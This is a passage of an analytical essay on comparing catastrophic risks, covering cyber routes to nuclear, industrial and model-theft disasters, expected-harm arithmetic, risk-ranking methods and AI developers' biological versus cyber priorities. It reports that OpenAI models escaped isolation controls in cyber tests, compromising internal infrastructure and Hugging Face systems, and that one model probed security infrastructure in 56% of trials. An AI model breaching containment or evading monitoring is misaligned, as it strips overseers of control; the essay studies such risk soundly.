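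### Four routes from intrusion to catastrophe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework justifies its strictest cyber threshold, Critical, partly by the danger of catastrophe from "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". *Path to Astra* (2026) put a model at this level for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

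Military systems matter most because of nuclear weapons. Terrorists need fissile material to build a bomb, but a hacker doesn't need any to set off a nuclear crisis, because the weapons already exist. In 1979, computers at the US air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system, and in 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. Neither involved hackers, but both show that false data can reach the people who advise on retaliation. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has warned that some satellites and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country that finds an intruder in them may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing a first strike. There are strong barriers, though. In both false alarms, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles, and no publicly known intrusion has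 caused a nuclear crisis.

The industrial route has a closer precedent. In 2017, hackers put malware into the system meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. The plant did shut down, and nothing escaped. Causing a release is hard because attackers need detailed knowledge of the particular plant, and mechanical devices such as relief valves work without computers. These barriers may weaken. *Cyber chief*, a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

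Hackers can also steal dangerous research. In 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused a group linked to Russian intelligence of targeting COVID-19 vaccine research. But stolen files don't supply materials or practical skill, which is where Anterola and colleagues would look for a real increase in biological risk. Stolen research would help a state with its own laboratories much more than a lone amateur, though a state has less reason to release a disease that could infect its own people.

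The fourth route is the theft of an AI model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the company's filters and monitoring. A model good at hacking could therefore help someone steal one good at biology. AI companies' systems are vulnerable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards during cyber tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In later tests modelled on that incident, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of trials without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

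OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models and requires several people to approve access. Researchers at RAND have judged that companies can't yet reliably protect weights from state hackers. A thief would still need a lot of expensive hardware to run a large model, which is less of an obstacle for a state than for a criminal gang.

### How developers classify these routes

OpenAI also mentions that cyber capability could enable other harms at its High threshold, which is below Critical. A model with High cyber capability that could also act alone for long periods might bypass monitoring and compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to Astra's possible Critical cyber abilities, which included stronger protection for the model's weights.

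Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in a 2025 report on its stronger safeguards, the company treats protecting model weights from theft as part of preventing catastrophic misuse. It therefore counts a stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon as a biological danger, and the hacking used to steal it as a security failure.

Other developers also deal with model theft mainly through security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' policies and counted controls against model theft as one of three basic kinds of safeguard. It criticised the policies for relying on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber, because companies may overlook dangers outside them. Fixed categories also make it unclear how to classify a disaster that starts in one category and ends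 in another.

California's SB 53 may not cover some cyberattacks that cause chemical disasters. Suppose a person hacks a factory with expert-level help from a model, and the resulting toxic release kills 60 people. The cyberattack clause doesn't apply, because a human directed the attack. The CBRN clause may not apply either, because a factory isn't obviously a chemical weapon.

### The arithmetic of enabling harm

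If intrusions raise the yearly chance of an event of severity H from p to q, their enabling harm is

(q − p) × H

The result is expected harm per year, not severity.

Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 1%, an illustrative figure, and that cyber intrusions raise it to 1.01%. If the war would directly kill 360 million people, the enabling harm is 0.0001 × 360 million, or 36,000 expected deaths a year. That is slightly more than the harm from all direct cybercrime losses, which are about $500 billion a year, equivalent to about 35,000 deaths at the official US value of a life.

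The next table shows how much the estimate depends on that guess and on which war the analyst has in mind. All figures are expected deaths per year.

| Rise in yearly chance | India–Pakistan war, 27 million direct deaths | US–Russia war, 360 million direct deaths | US–Russia war with famine, 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 27,000 | 360,000 | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,700 | 36,000 | 500,000 |
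| 1 in 100,000 | 270 | 3,600 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 27 | 360 | 5,000 |

The highest figure is about 185,000 times the lowest, and no evidence could show which row is right. Historians would have to count wars over about four million years to distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 1.01%.

The guess is easier to debate when it is split into parts. Suppose a serious intrusion into nuclear command systems has a 2% chance of happening each year, and an intrusion raises the chance of war by half a percentage point. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000 again. Military engineers can dispute the 2%, and historians of past crises can dispute the half point. If AI raises the chance of an intrusion from 2% to 3%, it is responsible only for the additional 18,000 expected deaths a year, rather than all the harm that hacking enables.

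The difference q − p can also be negative. An intrusion might prevent a war by revealing that an opponent isn't preparing to attack, so an analyst who counts only dangerous intrusions will overestimate the total.

The formula gives much smaller numbers for industrial releases. If a release kills 3,000 people, hackers would have to cause about twelve of them a year to match the direct losses from cybercrime. Enabling harm outweighs those direct losses only when H is enormous, and that is also when q − p is hardest to estimate.

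### Counting the same deaths twice

The 36,000 expected deaths in the main example would occur in a nuclear war, so a team estimating nuclear risk will already have included them. If a cyber team also includes them, adding the two totals counts them twice. The table treats the direct cyber losses as equivalent to 35,000 deaths.

| Method | Nuclear | Cyber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams claim the shared deaths | 3,636,000 | 71,000 | 3,707,000 |
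| Count by final harm | 3,636,000 | 35,000 | 3,671,000 |
| Count by cause | 3,600,000 | 71,000 | 3,671,000 |

The mistake adds only 1% to the overall total, so a check on that total could easily miss it. But assigning the shared deaths to cyber doubles the cyber figure, which matters much more to someone setting a cyber budget.

Counting by final harm means classifying every death in a nuclear war as nuclear, whatever started the war. The rule is simple, and two analysts will usually agree on how to apply it. But it doesn't count preventing wars as a benefit of cyberdefence, so a government that relied on the rule would probably spend too little on protecting military networks.

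Counting by cause gives cyberdefence that credit, but it works badly when a disaster has several necessary causes. If a war happens only because an intrusion coincides with a faulty sensor, the analyst has to assign all the deaths to one cause or split them arbitrarily.

The third remedy is to draw one causal graph, with arrows from causes to intermediate events and then to final harms. Each death appears once, at the end of the graph. For each cause, the analyst reports how many deaths would be avoided without it. In the example, that is 71,000 deaths for cyberattacks and 3,636,000 for nuclear weapons. These contributions overlap, so adding them would count some deaths twice. Chin distinguishes first-order from second-order effects but draws a separate causal pathway for each kind of AI risk. A nuclear crisis that begins with a hack involves two of those pathways, so the analyst would have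 to join them.

A graph is the most informative of the three options, but it requires a probability for each arrow, and a neat diagram can make guessed probabilities look like measurements. Counting by final harm is enough for a severity scale, but setting budgets requires a graph's estimates of each contribution, with the guesses clearly marked.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. The companies have not named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer "post-quantum"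 standards, which rely on different mathematics.

All four routes to catastrophe involve systems that use cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that critical infrastructure and nearly all other modern technology depend on cryptography. The agency added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to methods in use. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

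The discovery would rank near the bottom of any severity scale based on recorded harm. Neither company has reported an attack that used it, and there are no recorded deaths. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week, but the fall is a poor measure of the damage. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) note in *The world is not ending* that cybersecurity shares soared, and they describe mixed messages that confused even experts. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves.

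The severity depends on what happens next, so a single score would have to cover several different outcomes. If everyone switches to the new standards before a hostile group makes the same discovery, the main cost will be that of switching early. If a foreign intelligence service gets there first, it may be able to read messages it stored years ago, and no later upgrade can make those secret again. In the worst case, an intrusion into military systems leads to war.

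How quickly organisations switch to quantum-resistant encryption matters as much as how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the British deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If the weaknesses added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a nuclear war for each year that critical military systems stayed exposed, a switch taking half a year would add 1 in 20,000 in total, and one taking four years would add 1 in 2,500, eight times as much. The later years could be worse, since *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

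An analyst could reasonably record the direct harm as close to zero and list the possible disasters separately, each with its assumptions. Companies can strengthen safeguards before the harm is scored, and both companies are already doing so to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Whether enabling arguments prove too much

Almost any danger looks catastrophic if its severity includes everything it might lead to. An epidemic could bring down a government and start a war. AI-written propaganda could push two nuclear states towards conflict, and so could a chemical attack that one of them blames on the other. With H at 360 million deaths, each of these would match all the direct losses from cybercrime by adding only about 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of war. Nobody can disprove an estimate that small, and a cyber agency that wants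 more funding has an incentive to choose a larger one.

Leaving out enabling harm is also a guess, because it sets q − p at zero, which is probably wrong for hacking. A better approach is to require analysts to name each step of the route and the barriers along it, and to say whether anyone has ever got part of the way, as the hackers at the Saudi plant did. Their claims also have to fit the overall estimate. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1% and analysts in twenty domains each attribute 0.1 percentage points to their own, the claims add up to 2%, so either some are too high or several count the same wars.

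The same rules have to apply to every domain. If hacking and epidemics each raise the yearly chance of the same war by 1 in 10,000, each adds 36,000 expected deaths a year to its total, and the difference between the two totals stays the same.

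## What a single ranking leaves out

Indirect deaths, fear and enabling harm can all go into a severity estimate, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind of harm counts. The case against a single ranking starts from this problem:

1. An epidemic and a power failure do harms that differ in kind.
2. People don't agree on how much weight each kind of harm should have.
3. The order of the events depends on those weights.
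4. A single ranking therefore reflects its makers' weights as much as it reflects the risks.

The harms differ in kind but can still be compared. Even without a common unit, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is clearly worse than a power cut that spoils the food in one town's freezers. The kinds of harm also overlap, since blackouts kill people and epidemics close businesses.

People also disagree about weights. The ratios implied by AI thresholds and surveys range from $10,000 to roughly $100 million per person, and weights for public fear or lost trust in government are even less settled. But the disagreement has limits, because few people in a rich country would defend a value of $10,000 per life.

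The order depends on the weights only for close pairs, such as the outbreak and the cyberattack described at the start, whose order changes at $14.6 million per death. People who disagree about weights can also produce similar rankings. In one experiment, 218 risk managers ranked health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Their rankings were similar even though they didn't always agree on which features of a risk mattered most.

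### Neither worse nor equally bad

Some philosophers argue that certain pairs of options have no correct order. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang calls such options incomparable and uses "incommensurable" for things without a common unit of measurement. Her distinction is useful because two disasters, like the epidemic and the spoiled food, can lack a common unit and still have an obvious order.

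The best-known argument for incomparability is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a mild pandemic kills 5,000 people in one country and costs it $5 billion. A grid failure there leaves 20 million people without power for three days, kills 660 and costs $65 billion. The two events are equally bad if preventing a death is worth about $13.8 million, so someone who finds every value from $8 million to $20 million reasonable can't say that either event is worse.

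Although neither event is worse, they don't seem to be equally bad either. If they were, lowering the pandemic's death toll from 5,000 to 4,999 would make it the lesser disaster, and hardly anyone would say that one fewer death is enough to do that.

One reply is that the events have an order that people don't know. Another, from the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" and "worse" are vague words, like "bald", and that close cases have no definite answer.

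Chang thinks such events are comparable after all. We can start with a pandemic that kills 5 million people, which is clearly worse than the grid failure, and remove one death at a time until 5,000 remain. If removing one death can't make a comparable pair incomparable, the two events are still comparable at the end. Since neither is worse and they aren't equal, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". One objection is that similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after nearly all the grains are gone. Chang considers this resemblance but denies that her argument has the same flaw.

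On any of these accounts, a narrow lead in a common score is a poor reason to move money. For example, the pandemic leads by $76.0 billion to $74.4 billion when lives are valued at the official US figure.

### Advice to the US Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security has to prepare for terrorism, hurricanes and pandemics, and Congress asked for a study of how well it analysed these risks. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considers whether the department could combine them. It distinguishes integrated analysis, which puts every risk on a common metric, from comparative analysis, which sets risks side by side without one.

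The committee recommended that, at least for now, the department "should not attempt an integrated risk assessment across its entire portfolio of activities". It concluded that no single indicator could meaningfully combine terrorism with natural disasters, and that trying to build one would probably mislead. It favoured comparative analysis instead. If analysts do use a weighted sum, the committee wanted them to also report the separate figures behind it.

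Much of the committee's reasoning is about likelihood, which is harder to estimate for terrorism than for floods. Hydrologists have decades of flood records, while terrorists choose their targets and change their plans when defences improve. A severity scale avoids this difficulty because it leaves likelihood out. But the National Research Council also pointed out two problems that do affect severity: the social consequences of terrorism are hard to analyse, and analysts assess different hazards by different methods. The committee had also seen people trust a scale too much. In one briefing, a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 for protection and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. Nobody from the department could say whether the ratio of the two scores meant anything, but the presenters went on to compare other security measures in the same way.

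The department had been more hopeful in a 2009 working paper, which concluded that terrorism could be compared with natural hazards, though using the same scale might be a problem. The committee shared that concern about the scale but did not agree that the department should make the comparison. It also noted that the paper relied on an informal poll of self-selected analysts.

The Department of Homeland Security's later practice was closer to the committee's advice. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) kept the kinds of harm separate because department officials judged a single metric infeasible, and it put no dollar value on deaths. The assessment doesn't mention the committee's review, so the committee may not have been the reason.

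In *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2016), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's latest strategy review for describing hazards without ranking them. GAO argued that comparing risks helps to show where reducing them is most needed and to justify cost-effective ways to reduce them. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to prioritise risks. It also commissioned a new method from the research organisation RAND, which set out to answer GAO's criticisms in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018).

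A ranking can also prevent wasteful changes of mind. Suppose a government can't rank a pandemic programme that saves 100 lives against a grid programme, and it switches from the first to the second. A year later it switches back, but the only pandemic programme still on offer saves 90 lives for the same money. It couldn't rank that programme against the grid programme either, so each switch seemed reasonable, but the government now saves 10 fewer lives than it would have by staying with the original programme. A fixed ranking would have prevented this, but so would a rule against switching without a clear gain.

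### Ranking by deliberation

A group can rank risks without anyone fixing the weights in advance. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and others developed a deliberative method for this at Carnegie Mellon University, originally for environmental policy. Researchers first describe every risk by the same list of attributes. The group then ranks the risks in a workshop that takes five or six hours.

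1. Each participant reads the descriptions and ranks the risks.
2. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks.
3. Participants compare the two rankings and revise their own. Someone who said disruption mattered most but put cyberattacks last has to think about why.
4. The group discusses the risks and produces a joint ranking.
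5. Each participant gives a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) describes ten hazards by 17 attributes, including yearly deaths, deaths in the worst single event, psychological harm and disruption of government. Twenty-six volunteers in Pittsburgh and the Los Angeles area then ranked the hazards in three workshops. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* compares their rankings with the results of a nationally representative survey of 528 people, who saw a short summary and tabulated data but did not discuss the hazards. The table gives average ranks for seven of the ten hazards, where 1 is the greatest concern.

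| Hazard | Workshops | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Cyberattacks ranked last of the ten in the workshops and fourth in the survey. Participants agreed more as the workshops went on. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh, from 0.44 to 0.54 in a second group, and from 0.15 to 0.54 in a third.

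*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) concludes that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. The workshop rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with average yearly deaths, compared with 0.35 for the survey. This is an advantage only if the data on deaths are right. Lundberg and Willis put deaths from cyberattacks on infrastructure at zero in an average year and at no more than ten in the worst event. They did the research in 2010 and early 2011, before WannaCry and the studies of patients in attacked hospitals, so the last-place ranking of cyberattacks is out of date.

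The participants were also ranking overall risk, not severity. One group ranked a terrorist nuclear detonation first and another ranked it sixth, largely because people disagreed about how likely it was. A workshop on severity alone would have to tell participants to assume that each event happens.

Participants in a deliberation still apply their own weights, but they can find out whether they disagree about facts or about values, which a published score can't show. Officials can use deliberation for harms that are hard to measure, and *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the department adapted it to cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drugs and invasive species. However, 26 volunteers can't represent a country, and another group might rank the risks differently.

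### Ranking only the clear cases

A partial order ranks one event above another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. It doesn't require weighting the measures, but it leaves some pairs of events unranked. The table uses estimates by Lundberg and Willis of the largest single event of each kind in the United States.

| Event | Deaths | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
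| Pandemic influenza | 300,000 to 2 million | $70 billion to $200 billion |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 100,000 to 800,000 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| Toxic chemical accident | 3,000 to 20,000 | $2 billion to $700 billion |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0 to 10 | $100 million to $10 billion |

On the upper estimates of deaths and cost, the nuclear detonation is worse than the chemical accident on both measures, and the cyberattack is the least severe on both. This ranks four of the six pairs of events. The pandemic kills more people than the detonation or the chemical accident but costs less than either, so those two pairs have no order.

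Accounting for uncertainty leaves even fewer pairs of events ranked. Under a stricter rule, one event would count as worse than another only if its lowest estimate were above the other's highest on every measure. The chemical accident and the cyberattack could then not be ranked against each other, because their ranges for economic damage overlap, and only three pairs would remain ranked.

Analysts can also rank fewer pairs of risks as they include more kinds of harm. Lundberg and Willis rate disruption of government as moderate to high for the cyberattack and low for the chemical accident. Adding that measure leaves the pair unranked even on the upper estimates.

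A strict partial order is often too cautious. It leaves the pandemic and the chemical accident unranked, even though on the upper estimates the chemical accident is worse only if preventing a death is worth less than about $250,000. A sensible compromise is to rank a pair when the order holds for every value of preventing a death within a stated range. With the range of $7.8 million to $20.6 million used earlier, the pandemic is worse than the chemical accident. Only the pandemic and the nuclear detonation stay unranked, because their break-even value of $8.2 million falls within that range. Readers can then see which part of the order depends on a disputed value.

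### Separate thresholds for each domain

A company can decide whether a model needs stronger biological safeguards without knowing whether epidemics are worse than blackouts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds by category of risk, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight. It explicitly doesn't recommend a standard severity scale, and it leaves the final red lines to developers and regulators.

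Raman and colleagues want developers to estimate severity and likelihood where possible. Developers would compare a model with a suitable base case to judge whether it adds minimal or substantial risk, and leave a margin of safety for errors. The researchers argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because waiting for better data could mean acting only after harm has occurred.

Separate thresholds also let each domain use evidence that suits it. Biologists can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and security engineers can test whether it breaks into a simulated network, without having to convert their results to a common scale.

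If each domain has its own threshold, one may be much stricter than another without anyone noticing. Suppose a company accepts up to 100 extra expected deaths a year from biological misuse and up to $10 billion of extra expected damage from cyber misuse. At the official value of a life, 100 deaths come to $1.42 billion, so the company tolerates about seven times as much harm from cyber misuse as from biological misuse. It might have good reasons, such as the greater benefits of a model that writes software, but it should have to give them. A rough conversion is enough to find such a gap, even if it is too crude to set either threshold.

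### Harm averted for the money

Budgets need a different number, which is how much harm the next dollar would prevent:

harm averted per dollar = (expected harm without the programme − expected harm with it) / cost

Suppose a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a grid failure that would kill 660 has a 5% chance. The pandemic is about 150 times as severe, and its expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year is about 30 times the grid failure's 33. Also suppose a government has two sums of $50 million a year to spend.

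| Use of the money | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|
| First $50 million on backup power for clinics and home ventilators | 16.5 |
| Second $50 million on backup power | 2 |
| First $50 million on pandemic vaccines | 5 |

The first $50 million should go to backup power, even though the pandemic is far worse in severity and expected deaths. The next $50 million should go to vaccines, because the cheapest improvements to backup power will already have been made. No fixed ranking of the two hazards could have produced this answer. With different figures, vaccines might come first, but the government would still need to know what each programme achieves.

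A government with limited resources must choose between programmes, but it can do so without deciding which disaster is worse. Lundberg and Willis likewise note that decision-makers are really choosing between ways of reducing risk, and that liberty and fairness matter as well as efficiency.

Choosing between programmes can still require weights for different kinds of harm. If one programme saves ten lives and another prevents $200 million of damage for the same price, the government has to decide whether a life is worth more than $20 million. The National Research Council was more optimistic about using one quantitative model to compare programmes than to compare hazards, and likened this use to cost-effectiveness analysis. But cost-effectiveness analysis only shows the cheapest way to reach a given goal, so a government can't use it to choose between goals.

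That optimism is better founded where one programme helps against several hazards. Laboratories and trained epidemiologists help in both a biological attack and an influenza pandemic, and emergency crews need many of the same skills whether a chemical release is an accident or an attack. The number of epidemiologists and other public health staff employed through federal preparedness grants doubled between 2001 and 2006, and hospitals that received grants aimed at bioterrorism reported coping better with common medical disasters. Such a programme can be worth funding whichever hazard is worse.

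## Whether severity justifies putting biological risk first

Like a government with a safety budget, AI developers have to set priorities. They decide which abilities to test most thoroughly, which requests to block and which models to hold back. They have usually put biological risk first, and the usual justification is severity, since an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than a cyberattack. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of that justification, and developers have begun to change the order.

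### How far biology comes first

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to treat a model as a biological risk before they were sure this was necessary. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic provisionally concluded in May that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High in the same domain, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

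Since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, cyber risk has received at least as much attention as biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards for a model that OpenAI rates higher for cyber than for biology.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High | Critical |
| Main tests | Eight, plus two that OpenAI is retiring | Six automated tests, plus supervised attempts to break into a browser and an operating system |
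| Outside testers | SecureBio | Irregular |
| Scenarios | Three for High, each with a different pathogen and attacker; four in preparation for Critical | A flaw that a worm could exploit; disruption of critical infrastructure; a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems |
| Wider access for | Eligible life-science organisations | Vetted security researchers and defenders |

The number of tests is a poor measure of effort, because one supervised attack on a browser can take more work than several sets of questions. Delays are better evidence of effort. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

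OpenAI's remark about the "higher potential severity" of biological threats is also limited to explaining why it tests biology before chemistry, and doesn't mention cyber.

Anthropic's main policy still puts biology first, since it has no cyber threshold, but the company's safeguards treat biology and cyber more evenly. Anthropic says its publicly released Claude Fable 5 passes cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The model does the same with biology questions, over a range that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls sometimes comically broad. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its main CBRN threshold as for those that reach its cyber threshold.

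### The argument for biological priority

The case for putting biology first has four premises.

1. Biological attacks have the worst plausible outcome.
2. AI gives real help to people who lack expertise.
3. Defences against epidemics are slow.
4. Safety effort should follow the worst outcomes.

The last premise is too crude because it ignores whether the effort would achieve anything. A more careful defender would say that effort should be allocated according to how much harm it can prevent, and that rare, enormous epidemics cause most of the harm from infectious disease. Safeguards also have to be ready before the first attack, because deaths are irreversible and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

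Restrictions may also do less harm to legitimate work in biology. Few people need help with dangerous pathogens, but people who defend computer networks need many of the same skills as attackers. For example, defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits under its normal safeguards and 92% under a special programme for defenders. However, OpenAI also restricts help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, and vaccine researchers may need that help.

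These additions make the argument much stronger. It now holds even if a biological attack is unlikely, as long as AI makes one somewhat more likely and developers can reduce that added risk.

### The worst plausible outcome

The first premise is probably true if the comparison is between a contagious disease and the direct harm from a cyberattack. An epidemic can grow without further effort from the attacker, while the economic damage from the worst-case computer worm is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths at the official US value of a life. The premise is false for biological agents that don't spread between people, and doubtful if the comparison includes nuclear war.

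Critics point out that small groups have killed very few people with biological weapons. The anthrax letters killed five. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin, and is not known to have killed anyone with them. Defenders answer that these groups failed because they lacked skill, which AI might supply. That is a fair answer, but it makes the case for putting biological risk first depend on whether AI does supply that skill.

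The first two premises may also be about different people. OpenAI's High threshold covers novices who make known threats, and its Critical threshold covers experts who develop new ones. A known pathogen could still cause a terrible epidemic, but doctors may already have a vaccine or treatment for it. The worst outcomes probably require expertise, so evidence that AI helps novices doesn't show that it makes those outcomes more likely.

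### Help for people without expertise

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). These tests don't measure how well a model can help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the second kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, without an instructor, and set them five tasks that together model making a virus. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

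Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though that difference could be chance. More of them also reached almost every intermediate step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but those models could still have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

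So few people completed the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial's main comparison would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

On-screen tests produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computing problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and worked both with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training and mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that AI turns a novice into an expert. The models often scored higher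 alone than when novices used them.

The two studies used models from about the same period, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 probably comes mostly from differences between the tasks. A person in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong before asking about it, and then recognise a bad answer. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps.

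Experts had expected the laboratory trial to go differently. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
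| Median of those with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Actual share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Their error is a reason to be cautious about risk models that rely on experts to estimate how much AI helps.

### Knowledge and ability

The trial supports the objection that developers' evaluations measure knowledge more than ability. All four tests that OpenAI uses for its High biological threshold consist of written questions, some with images. Astra scored above OpenAI's guideline on three of them, but on one of the three only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised Astra's score on that test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, from 63% to 90%, against a guideline of 80%. Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to estimate an upper limit, but it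 means that training a model to refuse more can make it look more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its High rating.

Defenders of putting biological risk first point out that the trial used models from mid-2025 and that participants had four hours of training in how to use them. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models may give better advice, and people are getting better at asking for it.

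Knowledge also matters even when it isn't enough. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting the planning right and then a 1% chance of succeeding at the physical work. The overall chance is 0.4%. Perfect planning advice would raise it to 1%, 2.5 times as high. Advice could raise it further only by also helping with the physical work. Anterola and colleagues note that the barriers in the later stages are mostly physical or a matter of practical skill, and that few tests cover those stages.

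Evidence about skilled attackers is thinner. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1, the model's successor, still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. MCNAIR criticised the basis for that judgement, which may have included the views of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for its Critical biological threshold, which ask models to predict experimental results. In three of the tests, those results are unpublished.

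AI therefore clearly helps novices answer biological questions, but nobody has shown that it makes them much better at laboratory work. The public evidence on how much AI helps experts, who could do the most damage, is mainly companies' own judgement.

### Slow and fast defences

One reason Google DeepMind gives for protecting models that could help with CBRN attacks is that defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a leaked model could lead to great damage. It expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the harm from cyberattacks.

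It still recommends equal security for CBRN and cyber models, because the likely thieves differ. The people who would gain the most from a CBRN model probably couldn't steal one, whereas a well-resourced state might want a cyber model. This reasoning has a gap, because if a state stole a model and then published it or lost control of it, people who could never have stolen it could use it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra give some support to the optimism about cyberdefence. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. But OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches for the affected developers, using its skill at finding flaws to help fix them. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets.

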